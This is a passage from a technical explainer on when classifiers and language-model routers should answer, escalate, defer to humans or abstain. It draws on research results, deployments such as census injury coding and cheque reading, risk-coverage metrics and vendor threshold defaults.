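A model trained directly to predict the reducible loss sometimes did better than the new method, but it became less reliable when the loss function changed, because it had been trained on only one. The new method also worked well when it could choose among predicting, escalating and abstaining. On SNLI, with a penalty of 0.05 for escalating and a penalty for abstaining that varied from 0.1 to 0.8, its total loss, including penalties, was lower than that of versions that could only predict or escalate, or only predict or abstain.

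A shop should therefore recalibrate its router and try a simple confidence rule before paying for multiple labels per request. The more elaborate method makes sense if several clerks label a sample of requests and find many of the low-confidence ones ambiguous and many others clear.

### Letting each model decide whether to answer

Language models of different sizes often fail on the same questions, so escalating a hard question to a larger model often adds cost without correcting the error. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) tested cascades in which a small model could abstain for the whole system instead of always passing hard questions to a larger one. Compared with allowing only the last model to abstain, this cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average across six benchmarks, while the abstention rate rose by 4.1%.

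*DiSRouter* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach. It arranges five Qwen2.5 models in order of size, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with no central router. Each model either answers or replies "I don't know", which sends the question to the next one. The last model has to answer, so the system as a whole cannot abstain.

Each model learns to judge its own ability in two steps. First, it attempts each training question several times, and "I don't know" replaces its answer on questions it gets right too rarely. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and √(1 − α) for passing the question on, where α is the weight the operator puts on cost. A model maximises its reward by answering only if its chance of being right is above √(1 − α). That threshold is 89% when α is 0.2, 71% when α is 0.5 and 45% when α is 0.8.

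The table shows average utility on seven question sets, defined as accuracy minus α times cost.

| Weight on cost (α) | DiSRouter | GraphRouter, the best rival router | Always the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

At the middle setting, DiSRouter was right 77% of the time at a cost of 0.32, compared with 85% at 0.90 for the largest model. These costs include only the model that finally answers, because Zheng and colleagues treat the cost of earlier refusals as negligible. That is reasonable for a three-word reply, but it slightly understates the cost when a query passes through a long chain of models.

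The trained models were good at predicting whether they could answer a question. On a balanced set of 10,000 questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's decision to answer or pass predicted whether its ordinary answer would be right with 80% accuracy. A separate 8-billion-parameter classifier reached 71%, and a small BERT classifier 56%. An external gate may therefore be worse at predicting whether a particular model can do a task.

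When the router returns "I don't know," the shop still has to decide what to do next. A larger model might understand the joke, but the shop needs to ask the customer a question about the refund request and politely decline the dentist request.

### Returning a reason

*EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which specialised agents give a reason when they decline a request. The researchers tested it on an assistant for merchants at Shopify, an e-commerce company. A coordinator, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, sends requests to smaller agents based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One agent builds lists of customers and another writes queries about sales and other business figures. An agent that can't do a job gives one of four reasons and a short explanation.

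| Reason | Merchant's request | What was wrong | What the coordinator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | Customers who might want to buy shoes wholesale | Nothing defines interest in wholesale | Asked which signal to use |
| Insufficient input | Buyers of French horns, trombones or trumpets | The agent didn't know which products these were | Asked for the products |
| Missing capability | Men aged 30 to 50 | The agent can't filter by gender or age | Explained this and offered other filters |
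| Misrouting | Repeat visitors who never bought anything | Another agent first had to tag repeat visitors | Sent the request to that agent |

Without this training, the agent searched for invented tags such as "male" and the assistant told the merchant that no such customers existed. That is worse than an error message because the merchant might believe it.

To create training data, Xie and colleagues had four language models label about 13,800 real requests. They accepted an abstention label only when all four models agreed. They then fine-tuned the agents on this data and tested them on 4,000 requests, 476 of which called for abstention. A program checked whether each output was valid, and GPT-5 judged whether it was correct.

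| Result | Original agents | Reasons described in the prompt only | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 68.5% | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Customer lists, judged correct | 61.9% | 65.8% | 82.7% |
| Business queries, judged correct | 75.1% | 75.1% | 75.0% |

All of the improvement came from customer lists, where almost a quarter of requests required abstention, compared with fewer than 2% of business queries. Describing the four reasons in the prompt helped much less than training did.

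The judge is a weak point. Against the consensus of human experts on 1,050 requests, it had 88.3% accuracy, 82.4% precision and 77.8% recall. These figures imply that about 30% of the sample was in the class it had to detect, which suggests that class was faulty outputs. If so, the judge missed more than a fifth of them. Xie and colleagues also adjusted the judge's prompt using 1,050 labelled examples. If these were the same requests, the figures probably overstate how well the judge agrees with experts.

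Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a real improvement, so they can't easily explain a gain of 10 points, but a bias shared by the judge and the training labels could. GPT-5, the judge, was also one of the four models that labelled the training data, though with a different prompt, so it may mark abstentions as correct that a person would reject. As a labeller, it correctly identified only 45.5% of the ambiguous queries in a human-labelled set, compared with 87.6% of the missing capabilities.

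A separate human evaluation makes the result more convincing. In June 2026, the researchers ran EARS alongside the existing system on 2,000 randomly chosen requests, and outside experts rated the whole response. They judged 84% of EARS's responses successful, compared with 71.5% of the existing system's. Success requires a coherent reply with useful guidance, so a good clarifying question can count as a success before the merchant has answered it. On an automated score for whole conversations, EARS improved by only about 3%.

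The experts also checked the agents' decisions about whether to abstain, which were 93% accurate, with 93% precision and 70% recall. These figures imply that the agents should have declined about 400 of the 2,000 requests. They declined roughly 280 of those and attempted the other 120, or 30%. They wrongly declined only about 20 of the remaining 1,600, or 1.3%.

This training cost about $3,300. Xie and colleagues estimate that checking every request with a single language model instead would cost $90,000 a month at 10 million requests. Their approach suits a large company better than a small shop, which may not have thousands of past requests to train on.

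### Passing a case to the right person

Handing a request to a person makes sense only if that person is likely to do better than the router. A confidence threshold is based only on the router's uncertainty, while learning to defer also takes into account how likely the person is to be right. Developers collect past human decisions and train the system to hand over the cases where a person is more likely to be right, after allowing for the time it takes them. Suppose the router has a 60% chance of being right on each of two requests, while a clerk has a 95% chance on the first and 55% on the second. A threshold of 0.7 sends both to the clerk, but a deferral rule sends only the first. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed a version in 2017 that aimed to improve fairness as well as accuracy, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag developed a way to train the prediction and the deferral together.

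Training on past decisions assumes that people will behave the same way when they know that a machine has passed them the case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021). They asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. They used 80 photographs on which a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's own prediction was right for exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four kinds of message. Two of the figures below are calculated from averages in the paper.

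| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

Knowing that the model had deferred improved people's accuracy, possibly because they looked more carefully, although the experiment didn't test that explanation. Seeing the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall, raising it by 5.1 points on photographs that the model had classified correctly but lowering it by 8.7 points on the others. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so there were fewer wrong answers for a correct prediction to fix.

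The harm comes partly from the even mix of right and wrong predictions. Given those two effects, showing the prediction would neither help nor hurt if the model were right about 63% of the time. The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred, and at that rate the loss would fall from 1.8 points to about 0.7. Still, there is little reason to show a reviewer a prediction that the system has already rejected as unreliable.

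The low accuracy also suggests that the human fallback may be less reliable than expected. In the data Bondi and colleagues used to set the deferral rule, individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time. Accuracy in the experiment was much closer to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, although the participants were different people and the photographs weren't a typical sample.

### When part of the answer is missing

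A deferral notice can also make people's decisions worse. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians worked on three cases alone and then six with a model's predictions. For half of the clinicians, the system hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers decisions on conditions for which the system hid the prediction or would have hidden it.

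| Result | Clinician alone | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians missed as many necessary treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, though the difference in overall accuracy between working alone and receiving a deferral notice wasn't.

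This seems to conflict with the camera experiment, where the notice improved accuracy. One important difference is that the clinicians often saw predictions for the other conditions on the same screen. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that these predictions drew attention away from the hidden one, or that clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, though they had all confirmed beforehand that deferral didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and training.

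A shop could create the same problem by giving a clerk a form marked "Refund: yes" with the delivery field left blank. The clerk might issue the refund and never look for the parcel. A form that required a decision in both fields would be safer.

Seeing an AI's suggestion may also make people less willing to abstain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. A clerk who sees "shipping (suggested)" on the dentist request may be less likely to mark it "none of the above", which is the answer the shop needed from the clerk.

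### Falling back to a weaker model

Some commercial systems fall back to a less capable model for doubtful requests. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* said in May 2026 that the company may reroute requests to GPT-5.2 if automated systems flag them as possible cybersecurity risks. The doubt is about whether an answer could do harm, and a less capable model reduces that risk even if it answers less well.

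By June, OpenAI had also described additional checks for some GPT-5.6 requests about cybersecurity or biology. The user may see a message that the checks can take extra time, with an option to retry on a faster model that may handle complex requests less well. This combines two fallbacks, since the system asks the user whether to wait or use a weaker model.

A false alarm harms someone with a legitimate task. OpenAI expected its cyber measures to affect only a very small share of traffic, but it warned that legitimate security work could trigger them. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that earlier restrictions had created friction for people acting in good faith, and it offers approved users a way to continue such work without interruption. For a security engineer repairing a vulnerability, a weaker model's answer may be better than a refusal, but it could contain a mistake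 the original model would have avoided. Developers who test an application therefore need to log which model produced each answer, or they might attribute a mistake to the wrong model.

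## How much coverage is given up for fewer errors

Each threshold gives a router one level of coverage and one selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots these pairs to show how the error rate changes as the router accepts more requests.

### A curve from ten requests

Suppose the shop has ten labelled requests. The developer sorts them by the router's score and accepts only the top one, then the top two, and so on, calculating coverage and risk at each step.

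| Score | Right route? | Coverage if the router accepts this row and those above | Selective risk | Accepted errors as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.98 | Yes | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Yes | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | No | 40% | 25.0% | 10% |
| 0.92 | Yes | 50% | 20.0% | 10% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 0.85 | Yes | 70% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 0.74 | No | 80% | 25.0% | 20% |
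| 0.66 | Yes | 90% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 0.49 | No | 100% | 30.0% | 30% |

The three errors are the question about jobs (0.95), the dentist request (0.74) and the ambiguous refund (0.49).

The developer plots coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. The line stays at zero until 30% coverage, jumps to 25% when the router accepts the question about jobs, and then falls as the router makes more correct choices. With a perfect ranking, all three errors would come last and the line would stay at zero up to 70% coverage. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the line would hover around 30%.

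On this evidence, the shop should never stop at four requests, because accepting seven covers more and lowers the selective risk from 25% to 14.3%. But changing one label could reverse that result. A useful curve needs hundreds or thousands of requests, and even then its left end is unreliable because it depends on the few requests with the highest scores.

### One number for a whole curve

Researchers who compare many scoring methods usually want one number for each. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. For these ten requests, it is roughly the average of the ten selective risks, 0.153.

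Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives far too much weight to high-confidence errors. Suppose ten predictions are ranked from most to least confident. An error in first place adds 1 to the selective risk when only the top prediction is accepted, 1/2 when the top two are accepted, and so on down to 1/10, for a total of 2.93. An error in last place adds only 1/10, when all ten are accepted. The top error therefore counts 29 times as much, although it is accepted at only ten times as many thresholds.

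To fix this, Traub and colleagues divide the accepted errors by all requests, as in the table's last column, and call the result generalized risk. At a fixed threshold, this understates the error rate among accepted requests, and they still consider selective risk useful there. For comparisons across all thresholds, they want to measure the chance that an incoming request becomes an undetected error.

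The area under this second curve, AUGRC, is that chance averaged over all levels of coverage. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If a is the router's accuracy when it never abstains, and the AUROC compares right choices with wrong ones, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

On the ten requests, the router has an accuracy of 0.7 and an AUROC of 0.762, so its AUGRC is 0.238 × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.095. The 0.045 would remain even with a perfect ranking, and only a more accurate router could reduce it.

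AURC can prefer the worse of two routers. Each of these has handled ten requests:

| | Router A | Router B |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the errors in the ranking | 1, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| AUGRC | 0.115 | 0.200 |

Router A is more accurate than Router B, and its scores are informative, while B's scores rank decisions no better than chance. B still has the better AURC because A gave its highest score to one mistake.

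Traub and colleagues found the same reversal between two methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. It was caused by a few confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC had partly penalised the better method for mistakes in the labels. Across six datasets and 13 scoring methods, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

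AUGRC is therefore the better measure for shortlisting scores. But it also averages over levels of coverage that no shop would accept, such as 10%. If the review team can handle a tenth of requests, the developer should compare the curves at 90% coverage.

### One day's traffic

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests in a day, 500 of them out of scope. A gate stops 400 of those 500. It also stops 570 in-scope requests, 171 of which the router would have misrouted. The router receives the other 100 out-of-scope requests and 8,930 in-scope ones, and it misroutes 357 of the in-scope requests.

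The table compares this with a day when only 50 requests are out of scope. The gate and router have the same error rates on both days.

| | 500 out of scope | 50 out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Requests stopped | 970 | 637 |
| Coverage | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Errors with no gate | 1,028 of 10,000 (10.3%) | 603 of 10,000 (6.0%) |
| Errors with the gate | 457 of 9,030 (5.1%) | 384 of 9,363 (4.1%) |
| Errors avoided | 571 | 219 |
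| Correct routings withheld | 399 | 418 |

On the first day, the gate prevents 571 errors and withholds 399 correct routings, so it avoids about three errors for every two customers it delays needlessly. On the second day, it needlessly delays almost two customers for every error it avoids. The numbers of avoided errors and needless delays are equal when out-of-scope requests make up about 2.9% of traffic.

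Selective risk is lower on the second day because there are fewer errors to find. The gate is no better at picking them out, though a developer who watched only selective risk might conclude that it had become more useful. Stopping 970 requests at random on the first day would have avoided about 100 errors, and stopping 637 at random on the second would have avoided about 38. The gate avoids 5.7 times as many errors as chance on both days.

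At the earlier costs of 20 per error and 2 per review, the gate still saves money, cutting the first day's bill from 20,560 to 11,080 and the second day's from 12,060 to 8,954. It would keep saving money as long as each abstention cost less than 11.8 on the first day and 6.9 on the second.

When out-of-scope requests are rarer, they also make up a smaller share of the reviewers' queue. They account for 41% of it on the first day but only 6% on the second, when a clerk who keeps opening ordinary parcel questions may reasonably doubt that the gate is useful.

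### Reading cheques

In the 1990s, banks accepted lower coverage in exchange for fewer errors. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) describes a neural network system that reads cheque amounts and rejects doubtful cases, which go to human operators. The bank involved considered such a system economically viable if it read half of all cheques with an error rate below 1%.

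Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio report the result for a natural mix of business and personal cheques in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*. The other rows compare two versions of the system on 646 machine-printed business cheques. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Cheques | Correct | Rejected | Wrong | Wrong among those read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 50% | 49% | 1% | 2.0% |
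| Business cheques, earlier system | 68% | 31% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Business cheques, newer system | 82% | 17% | 1% | 1.2% |

The 1% is a share of all cheques, including those the machine rejected, so it is a generalized risk. In the natural mix, the machine misread about one in fifty of the cheques it did not reject. A bank that asks for "less than 1% error" should say whether it means a share of all cheques or only of those the machine reads.

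The newer system used a better model to raise coverage while keeping the error rate at about 1%. Rejections fell from 31% to 17%, which saved the bank more operators' time. But the test had only 646 cheques, so a 1% error rate is about six errors. By the exact bound given earlier, the true error rate among the cheques read could be as high as about 2.2%.

The system had two ways of declining. Its character recogniser had an extra "rubbish" class, which developers trained on badly cut characters. The system also rejected a whole cheque if the best reading had too small a share of the total probability of all readings that formed a valid amount. This works like a softmax over possible amounts. Banks began using the system in June 1996, and by 1998 it was reading millions of cheques a day.

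### Coding injuries

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects more than 200,000 descriptions of workplace injuries and illnesses a year, according to *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024). Each description needs up to six codes, for details such as the worker's occupation and the affected part of the body. A model assigns a code only if its confidence is above a threshold, and staff assign the rest.

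The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* covers the 2023 survey and three earlier years.

| Code | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 90% | 65% | 83% | 89% |
| Nature of injury | 94% | 73% | 95% | 72% |
| Part of body | 91% | 70% | 95% | 82% |
| Source | 71% | 50% | 92% | 84% |
| Secondary source | 91% | 73% | 94% | 79% |
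| Event | 73% | 66% | 93% | 81% |

Coverage fell sharply in 2020 because staff coded every case that mentioned Covid by hand, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The fall in 2023 coincided with a new classification of injuries. Coverage fell that year for all five injury codes but rose for occupation, which uses a separate classification.

These tables don't include matching error rates, and the closest published evidence is older. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) compared a neural network with the bureau's manual process on 1,000 cases that experts had recoded. The network coded every case, so the results are for 100% coverage. It got 91.9% of the body-part codes right, compared with 84.4% for the manual process, and 69.8% of the event codes, compared with 52.4%. Across all the codes, it made an estimated 39% fewer errors. The bureau has since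 changed its model, so these results don't measure how often today's automatic codes are wrong.

They do show why a high threshold could make the results worse. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes a way to choose the threshold based on the accuracy of the whole process. For each candidate threshold, the developer takes the model's code when its confidence is above the threshold and the human code otherwise, then compares this mixture with the experts' codes. The best threshold gives the most accurate mixture.

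Suppose the model is 60% sure of an event code. A shop that books deliveries automatically would probably withhold that choice. But if staff get only 52% of such cases right, sending the case to them lowers expected accuracy by 8 points and costs money.

Some of the remaining errors come from the classification itself, because a job such as "firefighter/paramedic" could belong to either of two occupations. The regional experts who recoded the 1,000 cases agreed only 70.4% of the time, before national experts settled their differences. Changing the threshold can't resolve a case when the form doesn't contain the information needed to code it.

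### A recent deployment that reports both rates

The US Census Bureau does a similar job each year, assigning one industry code and one occupation code to each of more than 2 million descriptions of people's work. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a coder based on Meta's Llama model that the bureau began using in late 2025.

| Share coded automatically | Previous coder | Llama-based coder |
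|---|---|---|
| Industry | 54% | 70% |
| Occupation | 43% | 68% |
| Both codes | 28% | 52% |

The last row matters most for the workload because, under the bureau's rule for the previous coder, both codes went to a clerk if either fell below the threshold. A router that must make two confident choices will always have lower coverage than the better of the two rows shows. Beckhusen and colleagues estimate that clerks now receive 500,000 fewer cases a year.

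A threshold of 0.82 gave an error rate of about 6%, the most that the bureau allows its clerks. That is a sensible limit, since clerks would otherwise do the coding. However, the developers trained the model further before putting it into production, so the current rate may differ. They also don't specify whether the 6% applies to each code or to each case. If it applies to each code and the errors are independent, almost 12% of automatically coded cases would have at least one wrong code.

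The savings may also be smaller than the coverage suggests. Beckhusen and colleagues ask whether a rise in referrals could cancel some of the savings, which would make sense if the cases left for clerks are the harder ones. The new coder also takes about six hours to run, compared with 20 minutes for the old one. That hardly matters for a monthly batch of survey forms, but it is too long for a customer waiting in a chat window.

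### Sending uncertain intents to a language model

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, by Zaera, Popa and colleagues at Telepathy Labs, uses a two-step design partly for speed. Their fast intent classifier serves a live dialogue system with tens of thousands of interactions a day. The experiments add a language model with 8 billion parameters to decide the uncertain cases.

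A clustering method stores typical patterns from the training requests and uses them to rebuild each new request's features. The uncertainty score measures how far the rebuilt features are from the originals. If they are far apart, the request goes to the language model with the classifier's shortlist of three intents.

The researchers fine-tuned the language model without any real out-of-scope requests. They used each training request twice, first showing the model the classifier's suggestions with the right intent as the correct answer, then showing it three wrong intents with "out of scope" as the correct answer. This teaches the model to recognise when none of the three options fits, so it may also decline an in-scope request when the right intent is missing from the classifier's suggestions.

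They tested the system on 6,492 real requests at three thresholds, each of which sent more requests to the language model than the last. They then sent all the requests to the language model.

| Requests sent to the language model | F1, fine-tuned | F1, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.852 | 0.831 |
| A moderate number | 0.857 | 0.826 |
| Many | 0.853 | 0.790 |
| All | 0.850 | 0.748 |

With fine-tuning, escalating more requests to the larger model made almost no difference to the results, so the company could save money by escalating fewer. Without fine-tuning, escalating more requests made the results worse. On public data from three other companies' chatbots, however, escalation helped the fine-tuned system, whose average F1 rose from 0.722 with little escalation to 0.761 with a lot.

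An F1 score doesn't show the trade-off between errors and abstentions. When the fine-tuned model received all of the company's own requests, it was right on 85.6% of the in-scope ones and caught 69.8% of the out-of-scope ones, with a precision of 50.8%. For every 100 out-of-scope requests, it therefore correctly declined about 70, but it also declined about 68 requests that it should have routed. That trade-off would be tolerable if the customer only had to rephrase, but poor if each refusal ended the conversation.

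Zaera and colleagues tested the score on data from a mattress retailer. Depending on the threshold, it escalated 84% to 98% of out-of-scope requests to the language model, and 53% to 87% of the in-scope requests that the classifier had got wrong. The classifier's other in-scope errors went unchecked. The researchers plot how many requests were escalated but don't give an overall percentage or report response times.

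Rodrigues and Vas measured response times of 2.4 milliseconds for a small encoder and almost a second for a language model. At those speeds, a router that escalated one request in five to the language model would take about 0.2 seconds on average. No customer would actually wait 0.2 seconds, though, because four in five would get an almost instant answer and the fifth would wait about a second.

### Why few operators publish both rates

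Few organizations publish both automation and accuracy figures, as the Census Bureau does. Solventum, which sells medical coding software, reports 75% automation, with accuracy above 95%, in customer data from February 2026. These are marketing figures, so they deserve less trust than a public agency's, but they at least show buyers that a quarter of the work is not automated.

Research papers often have the same gap. Lee's router kept 376 of 600 requests on the device, but this was in a test with simulated users. EARS, the system that Shopify's researchers tested, had a 78.9% pass rate, which doesn't separate wrong answers from wrong refusals.

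One likely reason is that an operator can count abstentions from the logs with almost no effort, while measuring the error rate among accepted requests requires someone to label a random sample of them.

### Default thresholds in commercial products

Most developers start with whatever threshold their product provides. The defaults look comparable because they all lie between 0 and 1.

| Product | Threshold | What happens below it |
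|---|---|---|
| Amazon Lex | 0.4 by default | Lex puts a fallback intent into its ranked list |
| Google Dialogflow CX | 0.3 by default | Dialogflow triggers a "no match" event |
| Cognigy | 0.4 by default, with a lower limit of 0.2 | Between the two, the agent asks the user to confirm |
| Microsoft's language service | Any value from 0.0 to 1.0, set for each project | "None" can replace the top intent |
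| Rasa | Chosen from the developer's own test results | Rasa runs a fallback, such as asking the user to rephrase |

The same threshold can have quite different effects depending on the number of intents. With a softmax over three intents, the top score can't fall below 0.33, so a threshold of 0.3 will never cause an abstention. With 150 intents, the top score can fall to 0.007, and the same threshold may reject many requests. Adding intents to a softmax router can therefore change its abstention rate even if the threshold stays the same.

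The formula used to calculate the score also affects which requests are rejected. Dividing the dentist request's highest similarity, 0.31, by the total for all three routes gives a score of 0.44, while the sharpened softmax described earlier gives 0.81 from the same similarities. At Uniphore's default threshold of 70%, a router would reject the request with the first formula and accept it with the second.

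Vendors sometimes change how they calculate confidence, and a threshold tuned on the old scores may not suit the new ones. In *FallbackClassifier threshold advice*, a discussion on Rasa's forum, a reply recommends a new calculation that should make the score more reliable. The reply calls the choice of threshold "still an open research question" and says it involves a lot of trial and error.

In some products, the threshold is only part of the rule for abstaining. Microsoft explains that its service can also choose "None" because a request resembles examples that a developer has added to the "None" intent. According to Google Cloud's documentation, setting the threshold to 0.0 in Dialogflow CX doesn't turn abstention off, because the service then uses the default of 0.3. Cognigy has two limits, and its 0.4 limit separates acting at once from asking the user, which is much milder than refusing.

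In *AWS Lex is not recognizing user intent*, a question on AWS's forum, a developer describes a bot with an intent for changing an insurance policy. Its sample sentence was "I want my husband's name removed from the policy". The developer tested it with a longer message from a customer whose husband had died of Covid and who wanted his name removed. Lex returned the fallback, although the correct intent scored 0.78, well above the default threshold of 0.4. The request was in scope, and most people would have understood it at once.

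AWS says Lex inserts the fallback into its list of alternatives at the threshold, which doesn't explain that result. Lex now also has a feature, off by default, that uses more advanced models. According to AWS's *NluImprovementSpecification*, developers can make it the main method or use it only when ordinary confidence is low, much like the two-step design from Telepathy Labs.

*Confidence and Fallback Intents*, a page from an old version of Rasa's documentation, recommends comparing the scores of right and wrong predictions on a test set before choosing a cut-off. The same approach works for comparing products. Suppose one product, at its default threshold, routes 90% of the shop's test requests with 6% errors, and another routes 75% with 4% errors. Neither is clearly better. To compare them fairly, the developer can lower the second product's threshold until it also routes 90% of the same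 requests, and then compare the error rates.

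## Why abstention rules weaken after deployment

A developer can tune an abstention threshold only on collected requests, which leave out the unanticipated ones where abstention matters most. The error limits described earlier hold only while new requests resemble the labelled sample, and the shop can't control what people type.

Suppose the shop wants at most 5% of routed requests to go to the wrong place. Its router accepts 90% of in-scope requests and misroutes 3% of those it accepts. It also accepts 40% of out-of-scope requests. When the developer tests the threshold, 2% of requests are out of scope and the selective risk is 3.9%. Then the shop moves its chat window to the home page, and more people ask about jobs, press enquiries and dentists. The table shows the effect on 10,000 requests if the threshold stays the same.

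| Out-of-scope share | Requests routed | In-scope requests misrouted | Out-of-scope requests routed | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8,900 | 265 | 80 | 3.9% |
| 5% | 8,750 | 257 | 200 | 5.2% |
| 10% | 8,500 | 243 | 400 | 7.6% |
| 20% | 8,000 | 216 | 800 | 12.7% |

The router exceeds the limit once about 4.5% of requests are out of scope, even though it handles each message exactly as it did in the test.

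The router can also exceed the limit without any rise in that share. If the share stays at 2% but those requests all become questions about jobs in the shipping department, the router might accept every one. It would then make 465 errors in 9,020 routed requests, or 5.2%.

### One threshold for familiar and unfamiliar questions

In-scope requests change too, as customers pick up new phrases or ask about new products. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied this problem with a BERT model that answers a question by picking out a phrase from a passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each experiment, half of the 8,000 test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, such as trivia questions or questions about news articles. Every question had an answer in its passage,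 so the unfamiliar half was out-of-distribution but still in scope.

Some methods could also learn from 2,000 questions in yet another collection, which represented the unfamiliar questions a developer might foresee. The researchers averaged their results over all 20 pairings of a foreseen collection with an unforeseen one.

They compared several scores. Test-time dropout runs the model 30 times with different parts randomly switched off. A calibrator is a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right, based on the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Unlike Platt scaling, it can change the order of the scores. The outlier detector uses the same information to predict whether a question came from SQuAD. The table shows how many questions the system could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right.

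| Score | Coverage, trained on SQuAD only | Coverage, with 2,000 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | Not tested | 37.9% |
| Top probability | 48.2% | 51.8% |
| Calibrator | 53.7% | 56.1% |
| Dropout, variance of the probability | 24.5% | 26.7% |
| Dropout, average probability | 57.5% | 59.6% |
| Calibrator with dropout | 58.4% | 60.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 76.8% (retrained model) |

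The calibrator methods used the extra questions to train only the calibrator, while the methods based on the top probability and the two plain dropout scores used them to train the question-answering model itself.

The outlier detector did worse than the top probability because it tended to reject unfamiliar questions that the model could answer. The model answered 40% to 48% of the questions correctly on four of the five other collections. A shop would make the same mistake if it withheld every oddly worded request, including ones its router could classify correctly, such as the joke about the parcel on holiday.

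When the top probability was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only about 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. A threshold strict enough for the unfamiliar questions would therefore withhold many correct answers to familiar ones.

Accuracy was 80% overall, but it also differed greatly between the two halves. With the top probability as the score, the system was right on 92% of the SQuAD questions it answered and 58% of the unfamiliar questions it answered. A developer who had tested the same threshold on SQuAD alone would have expected an error rate below 8% instead of 20%. The calibrator increased coverage mostly by answering more SQuAD questions, and it was still right on only 60% of the unfamiliar questions it answered.

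Kamath and colleagues examined 100 of these confident errors from one pairing and found that 62 were acceptable answers that the scoring rule had rejected. True accuracy on unfamiliar questions was therefore probably higher than reported, at least for that pairing.

The extra questions helped most when they resembled the unfamiliar ones. Two collections used web snippets, and questions from either one helped with the other. No collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. Preparing for foreseeable requests is therefore worthwhile, but it may not help with very different ones.

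Kamath and colleagues also tested questions that looked much like answerable ones but had no answer in the passage. These questions are closer to a router's out-of-scope requests. When low confidence was used as a sign that a question was unanswerable, the system handled 53.1% of questions correctly with the top probability and 54.0% with the calibrator. Giving every question the majority response would have scored 48.9%. A confidence score that works fairly well on unfamiliar wording may therefore be almost useless for the question about jobs in the shipping department.

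### Model routers outside their training domains

More recent evidence comes from RouterXBench, a test of model routers presented in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Each router decides whether Llama 3.1 (8B) can answer a query or whether GPT-5 should. The researchers trained the routers on general requests, mathematics problems and MMLU exam questions, then tested them on these and other collections. AUROC measures how well a router ranks queries by whether the small model can answer them.

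| What the router uses | AUROC, training domains | AUROC, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| The small model's assessment of itself | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| Differences in meaning among several answers | 0.573 | 0.548 |
| Margin between output probabilities | 0.520 | 0.497 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.490 | 0.513 |
| Highest logit | 0.497 | 0.493 |
| Classifier on a text embedding | 0.595 | 0.552 |
| Classifier on the small model's internal activations | 0.687 | 0.655 |

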